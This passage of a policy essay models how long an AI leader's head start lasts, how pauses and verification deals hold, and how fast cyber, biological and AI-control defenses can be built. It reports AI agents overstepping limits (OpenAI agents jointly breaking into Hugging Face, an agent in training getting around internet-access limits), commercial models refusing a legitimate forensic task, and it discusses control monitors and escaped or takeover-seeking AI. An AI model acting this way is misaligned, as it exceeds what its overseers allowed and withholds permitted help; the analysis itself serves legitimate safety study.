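Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + *u*)/δ, where *u* = δG₀/*a*.

The ratio *u* compares what the follower gains from diffusion with what it gains from its own research at the moment the leader halts.

In the earlier example, where the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up, the formulas require *u* to be about 3.9. If the gap between leader and follower is 100 points, then each month diffusion closes 13.3 percent of it and the follower's own research adds 3.4 points.

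| Months after the halt | Remaining gap | Monthly gain from diffusion | Monthly gain from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

Before the halt, the follower was gaining 16.7 points a month, fast enough to gain 100 points in six months. As it runs out of things to copy, it slows to a fifth of that speed by the end.

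A follower that copies nothing doesn't slow down in this way, so its catch-up time equals the leader's calendar lead. In a fuller version of the model, in which AI speeds up research and computing power grows, a follower that has as many chips as the leader and doesn't need diffusion closes a six-month lag in 4.4 months. Two followers with the same test scores can therefore take very different amounts of time to catch the leader.

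The AI Futures Project judges that catch-up time is about 12 months and that the calendar lead is four to eight months. Together, these judgments imply that diffusion supplies 94 percent of the follower's progress if the lead is four months and 58 percent if it is eight. The fuller version, with a six-month lead, gives 81 percent. The evidence on how much Chinese developers gain from distillation is too weak to show whether any of these figures is roughly right. If the real share is much lower, a leader that planned on having a year could be caught after seven or eight months.

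### How slowly a leader can move

A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely. If it advances at a steady ν points a month, the gap moves toward (ν − *a*)/δ. The gap never reaches zero as long as ν is at least *a*, the follower's monthly progress from its own research, because a follower can't copy from a leader it has already caught.

In the example above, the minimum speed is 3.4 points a month, a fifth of the normal pace. In Gan's fuller version, it is about 13 percent of the leader's full pace. Keeping up that speed takes little computing power, because he assumes that research speed rises only with the square root of computing power. The leader normally uses 50 percent of its computing power to make its models more capable, and it could cut that share to about 0.86 percent without ever losing its lead. At 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20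 months.

A leader can stay ahead and still have too little time to respond to danger. Suppose the leader in the example slows to 5 points a month. The follower never overtakes it, but the gap shrinks toward 12 points, and the catch-up time falls from 12 months to about three. The leader can then no longer pause for long without being caught if its own AI starts to behave dangerously. It also has little time to act if it learns that the follower is about to finish a carelessly built system.

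Policy can lengthen the catch-up time modestly. Halving diffusion raises it from 12 months to 14.9, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5. Governments would find either measure hard to carry out.

### What slowing down does to the risk

In Gan's model, danger comes both from using an AI system of a given capability and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both. A year of it at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. A leader that slows down reaches each stage knowing more about safety, but it also spends longer there.

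The table gives the chance of catastrophe from either program, depending on whether the first to finish its takeoff ends the danger from both.

| What the two sides do | First to finish ends both dangers | Both programs run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Leader alone keeps 5% of its computing for capability research and gives 25% to safety | 41% | 86% |
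| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

All of these numbers depend on the assumed 75 percent risk for a single unrestrained program and on an 18-month takeoff. With a 36-month takeoff, the 7 percent becomes 26 percent.

When a leader pauses alone, nearly all of the benefit depends on the middle column's assumption that the leader can end the follower's danger once it has finished. A 12-month pause cuts the risk by 51 percentage points under that assumption, but by only five without it. The pause makes the leader's own AI much safer, but the follower keeps racing and learns about safety at half the leader's rate.

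The low figures can be reached only if somebody stops the follower by force after the leader finishes, persuades it to stop, or protects the world so well that the follower's AI can do little harm. A leader that pauses is therefore postponing the decision about preemption until it has a safer AI. That is a real gain, since a misaligned AI would be a terrible tool for stopping anybody. But if the leader rules out force from the start and has no other plan for the follower, the figures in the last column apply.

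Sharing safety research helps if the leader can't stop the follower. When both programs run to completion and the leader pauses alone, the risk falls from 94 percent to 62 percent if the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader normally does. It falls to 47 percent if the follower keeps its slower program but adopts half of the leader's safety progress. The leader doesn't need superiority to share its research, but the follower has to be willing to use it.

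The timing of a slowdown also matters, and the model conflicts with the AI Futures Project's advice on it. The group wants most of the extra time to come late in the takeoff, when AI is most dangerous and also most useful for safety research. Gan finds that if the follower is racing, a monthly cap on the leader's risk raises the total risk from 80 to 97 percent, even though it lowers the risk from the leader's program alone from 75 to 65 percent. A rule that restricts AI research to older models raises the total to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader late in the takeoff, so the follower catches up, and its system is just as capable but less safe.

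The group's advice suits an agreement that binds both sides. In the model, a leader slowing down alone does better by spreading the delay over the whole takeoff. The group partly concedes this, saying that spending more time at lower capability might be better if protections against theft and distillation are weak.

### The clock on a mutual pause

A mutual pause reduces risk only slightly more than a unilateral pause of the same length. After 12 months, the risk is 27 percent if the pause is mutual and 29 percent if the leader pauses alone, assuming again that the first project to finish ends both dangers. But a mutual pause can continue past month 12, when a follower that was still racing would overtake the leader. Extending it to 36 months reduces the risk to 2.3 percent.

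But each side must be able to catch the other cheating in time, and Gan shows that this gets harder as the pause goes on, because the capability gap stays the same while both sides keep installing chips. He assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A follower that secretly resumes work on the first day needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.74. Inspectors who take ten months to detect cheating would therefore catch a follower that started on the first day before it reached the leader's level, but not one that started a year later.

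To find out how long governments would keep up such an agreement, he gives each country a score for every outcome:

- 2.5 if both pause
- 1.0 if both race
- 3.2 if it cheats and the other side never responds
- 0.6 if it keeps waiting while the other side cheats

If inspectors detect cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the cheater needs *w* months to catch up, the chance of detection in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A country that is caught ends up in a race and scores 1.0. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

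e^(−*mw*) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0.

This requires *mw* to be at least 0.383, which means a 32 percent chance of detection in time. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. At the assumed price, spending 1.5 gives a detection rate of 0.0556 a month. The agreement can therefore work only if the follower's catch-up time is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, and it falls below that in month 18.9.

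The date depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, neither side would sign. If the leader needs two months to restart its program after an alarm, the date is earlier, at month 10.9. If the follower makes a verified promise to match the leader's safety research, the date is later, at month 25.5. If the follower has as many chips as the leader, the agreement could not start at the assumed price.

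In this game, a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, but a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 percent of the time. A leader that believes a careless rival could kill everyone would want a much higher chance of detection. To hold the cheater's chance of success to 10 percent, even at the start of the pause, inspectors would need a detection rate of about 0.19 a month, more than three times the rate either country would pay for.

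Being overtaken may also be less dangerous for the leader than it looks. In the same scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still finishes first, in month 39.6, because its research is so much faster. The date when the follower catches up therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it to attack.

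### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a long mutual slowdown is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen, one of its authors, wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Another author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks that under present conditions humanity is more likely than not to lose control of AI (80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*).

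The two governments reach their agreement in 2029. They declare their chips, move them into data centers that the other side can inspect, and halt new training until they have agreed on rules. Training then resumes under a capability ceiling that both governments raise together, and companies must publish their algorithms but not their weights. In 2035 the governments pause again, with AI at the level of the best human experts. They keep these systems under heavy guard and use them to work on alignment for about five years.

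*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to the scenario, reports the scenario's estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips and that a secret program using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to become decisive. L would then be over ten years, because nearly every possible follower would be inside the agreement.

The post also argues against going much more slowly, because treaties break down. The nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades, but the 2015 deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Better chips and algorithms will also make it ever easier to train a dangerous system in secret. On this view, a pause with no end date leads to another race later, possibly in worse conditions.

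Five years is far longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's example, and Plan A lets computing power keep growing throughout. Its safeguard is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes how China would put its new data centers in Canada and America would put its own in Mongolia, each within easy reach of the rival's forces. If the deal collapsed, each side would destroy its own chips rather than let the other capture them. In effect, both sides would consent to preemption in advance, knowing what they would lose. This would work only if the owners destroyed their chips in a crisis, when they would most want to use them.

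A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement would rather restrict the supply of chips, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. That would slow Gan's clock directly, because growing computing power drives it. But it would also leave fewer chips for the AI systems that Plan A relies on to solve alignment.

### Widening the lead first

Anthropic argues that America should first enlarge its lead to 12 to 24 months, because close Chinese competition would push American companies to release models without enough testing and make governments hesitate to regulate them. It also says that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when America is far ahead. The plan relies mainly on chips. According to a forecast that Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

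A 12-to-24-month lead wouldn't necessarily allow a pause of twice that length. In the six-month example, the catch-up time was double the calendar lead only because the follower relied so heavily on diffusion. If Anthropic's plan to cut off distillation worked completely and no other channel remained, the catch-up time would equal the calendar lead. The leader could then halt for one to two years before being caught, still a large improvement on the present.

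It is less clear that a large lead makes the follower easier to bargain with. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the AI and ruining both countries. When the states are nearly level and neither fears that outcome enough, both race.

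A large gap makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. Suppose the winner takes everything and there is moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. If the two states are level, the paper's formulas imply that each would join a mutual pause if the harm from losing control were at least 0.8 times the benefit of winning. If the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning, it prefers to pause however small that harm is, but the follower joins only if the harm is at least 2.2 times the benefit. The follower expects to lose anyway, so it has less to lose by racing, and it has a chance to get ahead if the leader pauses.

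Anthropic's claim can still hold despite this result if the agreement offers the follower something better than staying behind. Astral Codex Ten suggests that China would accept Plan A partly because it is losing and would welcome an enforced tie. But America would be giving up its lead, and it may be least willing to do so when the lead is largest.

### The pauses of 2026

The slowdowns that companies have carried out lasted weeks. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company paused its riskier training environments for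 several weeks. In September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI paused further training of its most capable models and set no date for resuming.

Both companies were using their time to check and contain their own AI, and they probably gave up little of their lead over Chinese developers. In the 100-point example, even a complete halt of two weeks lets the follower close only about 8 points, and these pauses were partial. But the top American laboratories are only weeks apart, so a company that stopped alone for two months could lose first place to a domestic competitor long before any Chinese developer caught up.

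## How long defenses take to build and deploy

The company pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, and few defenses can be in place that quickly. Most take five steps: finding a weakness, designing a protection, testing it, producing enough of it, and getting people to install it. If the steps run one after another, the defense time, D, is the sum of their durations. Money can let them overlap, as in 2020, when governments paid for COVID-19 vaccine production before the trials had finished.

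AI shortens some of these steps much more than others.

| Step | Software flaw | New virus | What AI can speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the weakness | Search the code | Collect and sequence samples | Searching code, a great deal; collecting samples, hardly at all |
| Design a protection | Write a patch | Choose a vaccine design | A lot, though vaccine design is already fast |
| Test it | Check that the patch works and breaks nothing else | Run trials in people | Software tests; trials have to wait for people's immune systems |
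| Produce it | Copy a file | Run factories | Little, until AI can build and run factories |
| Install it | Get owners to update | Vaccinate people | Little |

### The Mythos head start

Cybersecurity is the best case to study, because one AI company has tried to give defenders a head start and has published figures on the results. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders and kept it from the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the partners, and more than 40 other organizations also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

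Anthropic didn't expect to have enough time to build defenses, which in the terms used here means it thought L was shorter than D. Piracy Monitor's *AI Platforms* quotes Anthropic's launch statement that defending the world's cyber infrastructure "might take years", while AI would probably advance substantially within months.

The model made the first step, finding flaws, very fast. Anthropic says it found thousands of previously unknown flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

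Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, benefited most from its early access. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's account that an earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. After a search with an early version of Mythos Preview, Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Mozilla's technology chief, Bobby Holley, said that the number of defects is finite and that defenders can finally find them all.

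That may be true of Firefox, but few other organizations control nearly every step, including installation, as Mozilla does. Mozilla employs the people who write Firefox, and most copies update themselves.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do, and complains that Anthropic withholds the details that would let outsiders check. Mozilla's jump from 22 flaws to 271 doesn't refute him, since its staff had more practice by the second search and may have looked harder. If he is right, the head start helped defenders less than Anthropic claimed, because attackers could have found the same flaws with models already on sale.

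### The queue for repairs

Schneier's other complaint was that almost none of the flaws had been fixed, and Anthropic's own numbers support him. Anthropic reports flaws in open-source software to each program's maintainers, who are often volunteers. Its count for May 22, preserved on the security mailing list Openwall (2026), was 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 and knew of patches for 629. Reviewers had confirmed only 1,862 of these before they were reported, and the other 3,225 went to the maintainers without an independent check.

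Over those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and finished about three patches a day. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the reports they already had, even if no more arrived. Some reports will never need a patch because the flaw is harmless or not real, and Anthropic is probably unaware of some repairs. But at least 28,000 more candidates had not gone to a reviewer or a maintainer.

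Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), puts the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. This may understate how long patching takes, because the average can include only flaws that have already been patched, which at the time were 75 of the 530 serious ones reported. Several maintainers, already dealing with many bad reports written with AI, said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* notes that asking a model to find a "problem" in some code takes almost no effort, while the maintainer has to spend considerable time on the resulting report.

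Companies that fix their own code go faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, those customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day. Those flaws may have been easier to fix, and the figure comes from Anthropic itself. Still, the contrast suggests that too few people have the authority and time to accept a repair. Anthropic's credits can cover the cost of having a model write patches, but not the time of the volunteer who has to check them.

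The figures also overstate the danger somewhat. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws when its detailed ledger showed only 202. (He works for VulnCheck, which sells data on which flaws to fix first.)

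Garrity wrote nearly five months into Project Glasswing, at about the time the defenders' head start ended. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which made a similar jump in hacking ability, 16 days after the project began, but OpenAI can monitor its customers and cut them off. In August, Z.ai publicly released the weights of GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at attacking the Chrome browser. Defenders therefore had about four months, during which they found far more flaws than they repaired.

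### From patch to protection

A patch protects only the computers it is installed on. *The Oracle's Gambit*, a study of AI release discussed below, uses a figure from the security company Edgescan, which reports that organizations in the software sector take 63 days on average to fix a known flaw. According to Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches, organizations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that criminals were known to be exploiting, and about 8 percent were still unfixed after a year.

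Attackers can do a lot of damage after a defense is ready but before everyone has installed it. Microsoft patched the flaw behind the WannaCry attack on March 14, 2017. WannaCry struck 59 days later and shut down unpatched computers across Britain's health service.

Software inside other products takes longer to fix. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a program that billions of devices use to secure their connections, and showed how an attacker could use the flaw to set up a convincing fake of a bank's website. The wolfSSL developers have fixed it, but device makers must add the fix to their own software, and owners must then install it. Some manufacturers will have gone out of business or stopped supporting the device.

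Discovering more vulnerabilities could also slow down the installation of patches. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. A hospital's computer staff would have to test each one to make sure it won't break anything, without extra people to do the work. Anthropic therefore also recommends measures that don't depend on a particular patch arriving in time, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping thorough logs.

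Releasing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw and build an attack against anyone who hasn't updated. This used to take days or weeks and now takes hours.

The US government has tried to speed up the middle of this process. In July 2026 the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that receives reports of flaws, checks and ranks them, and sends them to the government bodies and companies that need them. The Next Web's *The White House’s Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws* reports that nothing in the announcement suggested Gold Eagle could force a company to fix a flaw. The White House also didn't say which agency would run it day to day. Commey notes that the announcement gave no repair times, so outsiders can't tell whether Gold Eagle shortens D. It could help with sorting and duplicate reports, but it doesn't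 supply more maintainers or make anyone install a patch.

### The Oracle's Gambit

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses a game between an AI laboratory, a defender and an attacker to study how much a head start is worth. The laboratory moves first. It can release its new model to everyone at once, give it to the defender some weeks before the attacker, or withhold it from both. The defender and the attacker then race over a small number of software flaws, and each can attempt one action a week.

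The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. The share of protected machines then rises steadily over nine weeks, which matches Edgescan's figure of 63 days. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an attack, and can then strike every week until the patch has reached every machine. The attacker can also wait for the patch and work backward from it to find the flaw.

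Each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability that depends on the player's model. If a step succeeds with probability κ in any week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average, so a series of steps takes

1/κ₁ + 1/κ₂ + …

weeks. For Mythos Preview, the study puts the chances at 0.31 for detecting a flaw, 0.26 for building an attack, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it. Shipping a tested patch always takes one week. These formulas give the following averages for a single flaw, leaving out attacks that work backward from a patch:

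| Models in use | Attack ready | Patch shipped | Patch on every machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides have GPT-4o (2024) | week 39 | week 35 | week 44 |
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | week 12 | week 13 | week 22 |
| Both have Mythos Preview | week 7 | week 10 | week 19 |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | week 12 | week 10 | week 19 |

When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the defender ships its patch 25 weeks sooner but still ends up behind. In the study's full game, attacks become about a quarter more frequent, and the defender's total losses fall only slightly, from 13.8 to 13.2, where 1 is a week of unhindered attacks on one flaw.

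When only the defender has Mythos Preview, its losses fall by 28 percent, to 9.5, which is a limited gain. In the bottom row of the table, the attack is ready about a week and a half after the patch ships, when only about a sixth of machines have installed it.

The study attributes the Red Queen result to the defender's longer list of steps, but the result also depends on its estimates for each model. With GPT-4o, the defender ships first despite the extra steps. The attacker pulls ahead later because its estimated chance of building an attack rises more than sixfold between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, while the estimated chance of writing a patch rises about three and a half times. If patching had improved as fast as attacking, giving both sides the same model would have looked better for the defender.

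Those chances are estimates rather than measurements. They came from five simulated experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, all played by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Each read published test results and estimated how often a model would succeed. The study then varied the estimates at random, and an early release to the defender came out best in 80 to 95 percent of trials. But the random variation accounts only for how far the simulated experts disagreed, and they could easily share the same mistake because one model played all five.

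The study put the best head start for Mythos Preview at 24 weeks with two flaws and 12 weeks with one. The length also depends on how much delay harms the laboratory, which the study had to assume, so it offers 24 weeks as a rough guide at most. The study also assumes that the attacker can't get a comparable model anywhere else until the laboratory releases its own, but GLM-5.3 arrived after about 17 weeks.

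The most useful result may be that the defender's losses depended most on how fast it could test and write patches. If patches reached every machine in about two weeks instead of nine, attackers would gain nothing by reverse-engineering them.

### Biology

An AI, or a person using one, might also design a dangerous virus, and defenses against that take longer to build and deploy. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on January 11, 2020, and Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine two days later. Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine, made by Pfizer and BioNTech, on December 2, which was 326 days after the sequence was published. An AI that had designed Moderna's vaccine instantly would have saved only two days, because most of the rest of the year went to trials and manufacturing.

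Vaccinating people after the vaccines were authorized also took a long time. By the end of 2021, about half the world's people had completed a first course of vaccination, but in the poorest countries fewer than one person in ten had received even one dose.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut the time needed to develop a vaccine from 326 days to 100, and the G7 governments backed this target in 2021. Meeting it depends on work done before an outbreak, such as testing prototype vaccines for each family of viruses and keeping trial sites and factories ready. This preparation takes years. A leading AI project could use its lead to prepare, but it couldn't make the vaccine until the virus existed. Even if the target were met, people would have no vaccine for the first 100 days, and most would wait much longer.

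Other defenses would have to protect people during that time. The estimates below are rough judgments based mostly on the COVID-19 pandemic:

- **Detection.** The United States began national monitoring of wastewater for the COVID-19 virus in September 2020. About three years later it covered roughly 40 percent of the population, and it looks mainly for known diseases. To catch an unfamiliar virus, laboratories would have to sequence nearly everything in a sample. They could do this at major airports within a year or so, but a national network would probably take two to four years.
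- **Protective equipment.** A good respirator works against any airborne virus, including one nobody has seen before. During 2020 the manufacturer 3M raised its American output of N95 respirators from about 22 million a month to about 95 million, still less than one for every three Americans. Governments that start after the alarm should expect to need about a year. Those with stockpiles could hand out respirators within weeks.
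- **Air cleaning.** Portable filters are already on sale, and hospitals could have them within months. Some lamps emit a kind of ultraviolet light, called far-UVC, that kills germs and seems to be safe around people, though researchers are still studying its long-term effects. The United States had 5.9 million commercial buildings in 2018, counting schools and hospitals. To equip them all in three years, installers would have to finish about 5,400 a day, so five to ten years is more realistic.

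These estimates assume ordinary factories. The very fast factories in Vitalik Buterin's reply to *AI 2027* would shorten production time, but not necessarily the wait for permission from regulators and landlords.

### Defenses against a misaligned AI

Better software and air filters would also help against a misaligned AI, since it might attack through computers or with a biological virus. It might also copy itself onto rented or stolen chips, or trick people into working for it. Defenders would need to find and shut down those copies, and to check whether callers are who they claim to be. Some early tools exist for checking callers. At one bank in Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

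Most research is instead about how a developer can keep its own AI under control. According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, the most viable methods use trusted weaker AI systems to constrain untrusted stronger ones. The weaker systems can monitor the stronger ones, help train them and strengthen important computer systems against them. In an early experiment published in 2023, Redwood Research had GPT-4 write short programs and sometimes try to hide a flaw in them. The weaker GPT-3.5 checked the programs, and people inspected a few of the most suspicious.

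Forethought points out that these methods work less well if AI improves rapidly. The leader would need them most in a fast takeoff, but the monitor might then be so much weaker than the system it monitors that it can't interpret that system's behavior.

It also protects only against AI whose developer uses it, and a careless follower may not. Even a leader that shares its methods can't run the follower's monitors.

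The Hugging Face break-in shows how immature both kinds of defense are. Commey recounts that OpenAI was testing an internal model with some safeguards reduced, and its agents worked together without permission and got onto the internet. Hugging Face's team then had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events without help from the commercial models that refused the job. OpenAI's model was presumably far weaker than the systems that worry people most.

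Testing is the hardest step to plan for. An engineer can test a software patch by attacking the patched program, but nobody can test a defense against a superhuman AI without building such an AI. A defense that stops today's models may not stop a much better one. D for this threat is therefore unknown, and there may never be a good enough defense.

### Defense times against three leads

The table compares these defense times with leads of 4, 12 and 36 months. It assumes that work on the defenses begins when the lead does, and that people still do most of the physical labor. Only the software rows and the COVID-19 vaccine figures are based on measurements, and even their projections are guesses.

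| Defense | Likely time | After 4 months | After 12 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs to software that updates itself | Weeks to months | Mostly done | Done | Done |
| Repairs to open-source software, installed widely | 1 to 4 years | A few urgent flaws | Important programs | Most programs, but few old devices |
| Respirators for essential workers | About a year, or weeks from a stockpile | Only from stockpiles | Mostly done | Done |
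| Readiness to make a vaccine in 100 days | Several years | Plans | Some prototypes | Perhaps ready for familiar virus families |
| National detection of unknown viruses | 2 to 4 years | Trials | Major airports | Perhaps complete |
| Clean air in most public buildings | 5 to 10 years | Some hospitals | Hospitals and some schools | A minority of buildings |
| Protection against a misaligned superhuman AI | Unknown | No | Probably not | Unknown |

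A four-month lead leaves time to secure little beyond software whose maker can push out updates. A year is enough for a good deal of emergency work. Three years would be enough for most of what governments already know how to do, apart from refitting buildings.

These comparisons treat the lead and the defense time as known, but a real leader would be unsure of both. Commey's formula for a private window, given earlier, allows for that uncertainty. His baseline guess is that attackers find a substitute after 1.05 years on average. Under that assumption, defenders who need five months on average have a 50 percent chance of finishing in time if the window is four months, 70 percent if it is a year and 72 percent if it is three years. For a defense that takes two years on average, the chances are 13, 26 and 34 percent. The third year adds little because attackers have usually found another model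 by then. A leader that promises defenders a three-year window may also not have a three-year lead.

### The adaptation buffer

The first developer to reach a new AI capability usually spends a great deal to do so. The cost then falls until almost anyone can have it. In 2025, Helen Toner, a CSET researcher and former OpenAI board member, suggested that governments treat the time in between as an "adaptation buffer". She doubts that they can stop the spread for long without very intrusive controls, and would rather they used the buffer to make society more resilient.

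The buffer lasts until a capability becomes cheap and common, while L ends earlier, as soon as one careless follower has a dangerous system. If the danger is that criminals will misuse AI, the end of the buffer is the more relevant date. If one misaligned system could cause a catastrophe, the leader has only until L ends, and planning around the buffer would leave it with too little time.

A buffer does no good if defenders spend it issuing warnings and never deploy anything, and Project Glasswing gives some reason to worry about this. Garrity found that five months into the project, fewer than 10 percent of the flaws discovered had reached a maintainer. Delay was also risky, because in 18 cases a program's maintainers had already fixed the flaw by the time Anthropic reported it, which suggests that other people were finding the same flaws. Commey argues that without records of what defenders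 deployed, nobody can tell a head start from "privileged access that never became protection". He proposes tying each stage of a release to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems.

But Firefox's users got 271 fixes, and companies made thousands of patches to their own code. The time helped organizations that could find flaws, fix them and install the fixes without waiting for anyone else. Everyone else might have benefited more if the money had gone to maintainers and the people who install updates.

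Defenders won't necessarily get more done with a longer buffer, either, because people work to deadlines. Software companies usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before its discoverer publishes the details. Landolt and colleagues cite a model by Arora, Telang and Xu in which a deadline like this works better than immediate publication or indefinite secrecy, because it pushes the company to hurry. If a leader announced that it was three years ahead, some defenders would probably take all three years to prepare.

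Some of the work can also start before the lead does. Forethought expects that if AI takes over AI research by the end of 2027, it will do so in a world much like today's. If that happens in 2035, governments and companies will have had years to get used to weaker AI and to use it in their defenses, though criminals will have had those years too. Respirators, air filters and prototype vaccines don't depend on advanced AI. A defense that takes three years needs a lead of only one year if a government starts work two years before the lead begins.

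## Whether defense can hold once rivals have equal capability

Finishing the defenses before the lead runs out is enough only if they keep working as one follower after another builds AI as capable as the leader's. If the defenses hold against an equal opponent, the lead has to last only until people have installed them. If they don't, a longer lead only postpones the catastrophe, and the leader would need a lasting way to prevent anyone from building dangerous systems, through force or agreement.

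Suppose that once followers have caught up, there is a fixed chance *p* each year that one of their systems causes a catastrophe. The chance of getting through *T* years without one is (1 − *p*)ᵀ. If good defenses hold *p* to 0.1 percent, the world has a 98 percent chance of getting through 20 years, compared with 36 percent if *p* is 5 percent. Both values of *p* are invented. Three more years of lead would delay the start of those 20 years but would not lower *p*.

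A follower whose AI is as capable as the leader's can still be weaker if it has fewer chips, because it can run fewer copies. Whether defense can hold depends partly on how much that difference matters.

### Why a good AI might fail to stop a bad one

Byrnes is pessimistic about defense because he thinks attack is easy, people distrust powerful AI, resources are limited, and bad AGIs need to be prevented from existing. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems.

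The main argument that attack is easier than defense is that a defender has to protect every power station and water supply, while an attacker needs to find only one weak one. This advantage is greatest for attackers who only aim to do damage, such as terrorists or an AI that doesn't need to survive its own attack. An AI trying to take over has a harder task, because it needs electricity, chips, and people or robots to maintain them. If it brings down the power grid too early, it shuts off its own computers.

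Distrust of the defending AI is a harder problem. Nobody can yet verify that a very powerful AI is aligned, so people would be right to limit what it may do, even though the limits would slow the defense. Many defensive jobs need little trust. For example, an AI can search code for flaws without having power over anything else. But stopping an attack in progress takes more trust, because the AI might have to disconnect a hospital or shut down somebody else's data center within minutes.

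Letting an AI respond to attacks without human approval would be dangerous too. *Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster*, a chapter in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems react to one another and do great harm before people understand what is happening. It compares this to the sudden stock market crash of 2010. Requiring human approval slows a defense down, but it gives people a chance to notice a false alarm.

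The law restricts a good AI more than a bad one. An escaped AI can break into servers, steal money and blackmail people, while a security company's AI may protect its clients' computers but can't legally break into a stranger's. Police generally need evidence of a crime and have no authority abroad, and an army that acts abroad may start a war. A careless follower is especially hard to deal with, because training a dangerous model may be legal and the follower may sincerely believe the model is safe.

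But staying within the law has advantages. A lawful AI can use whole data centers openly, while an escaped one has to hide. Its operators can ask banks, phone companies and courts for help. Governments can also give defenders more authority in advance, though that means persuading legislators before anything terrible has happened.

Byrnes sees only extreme solutions. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, let a friendly AGI that they cannot correct defend the world, or build a massive defense system after an AGI had caused a catastrophe. He considers all of these unlikely, partly because responsible people would hesitate to use an AGI so aggressively and because an imperfect attempt could be disastrous. His argument is strong for attacks that need to succeed only once, but weaker for an AI that has to keep itself running while the rest of the world tries to shut it down.

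### The strategy-stealing assumption

The best-known reason for optimism comes from Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), which is named after an argument in game theory. In tic-tac-toe, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. An extra move never hurts in tic-tac-toe, so the first player would always win too, which is impossible.

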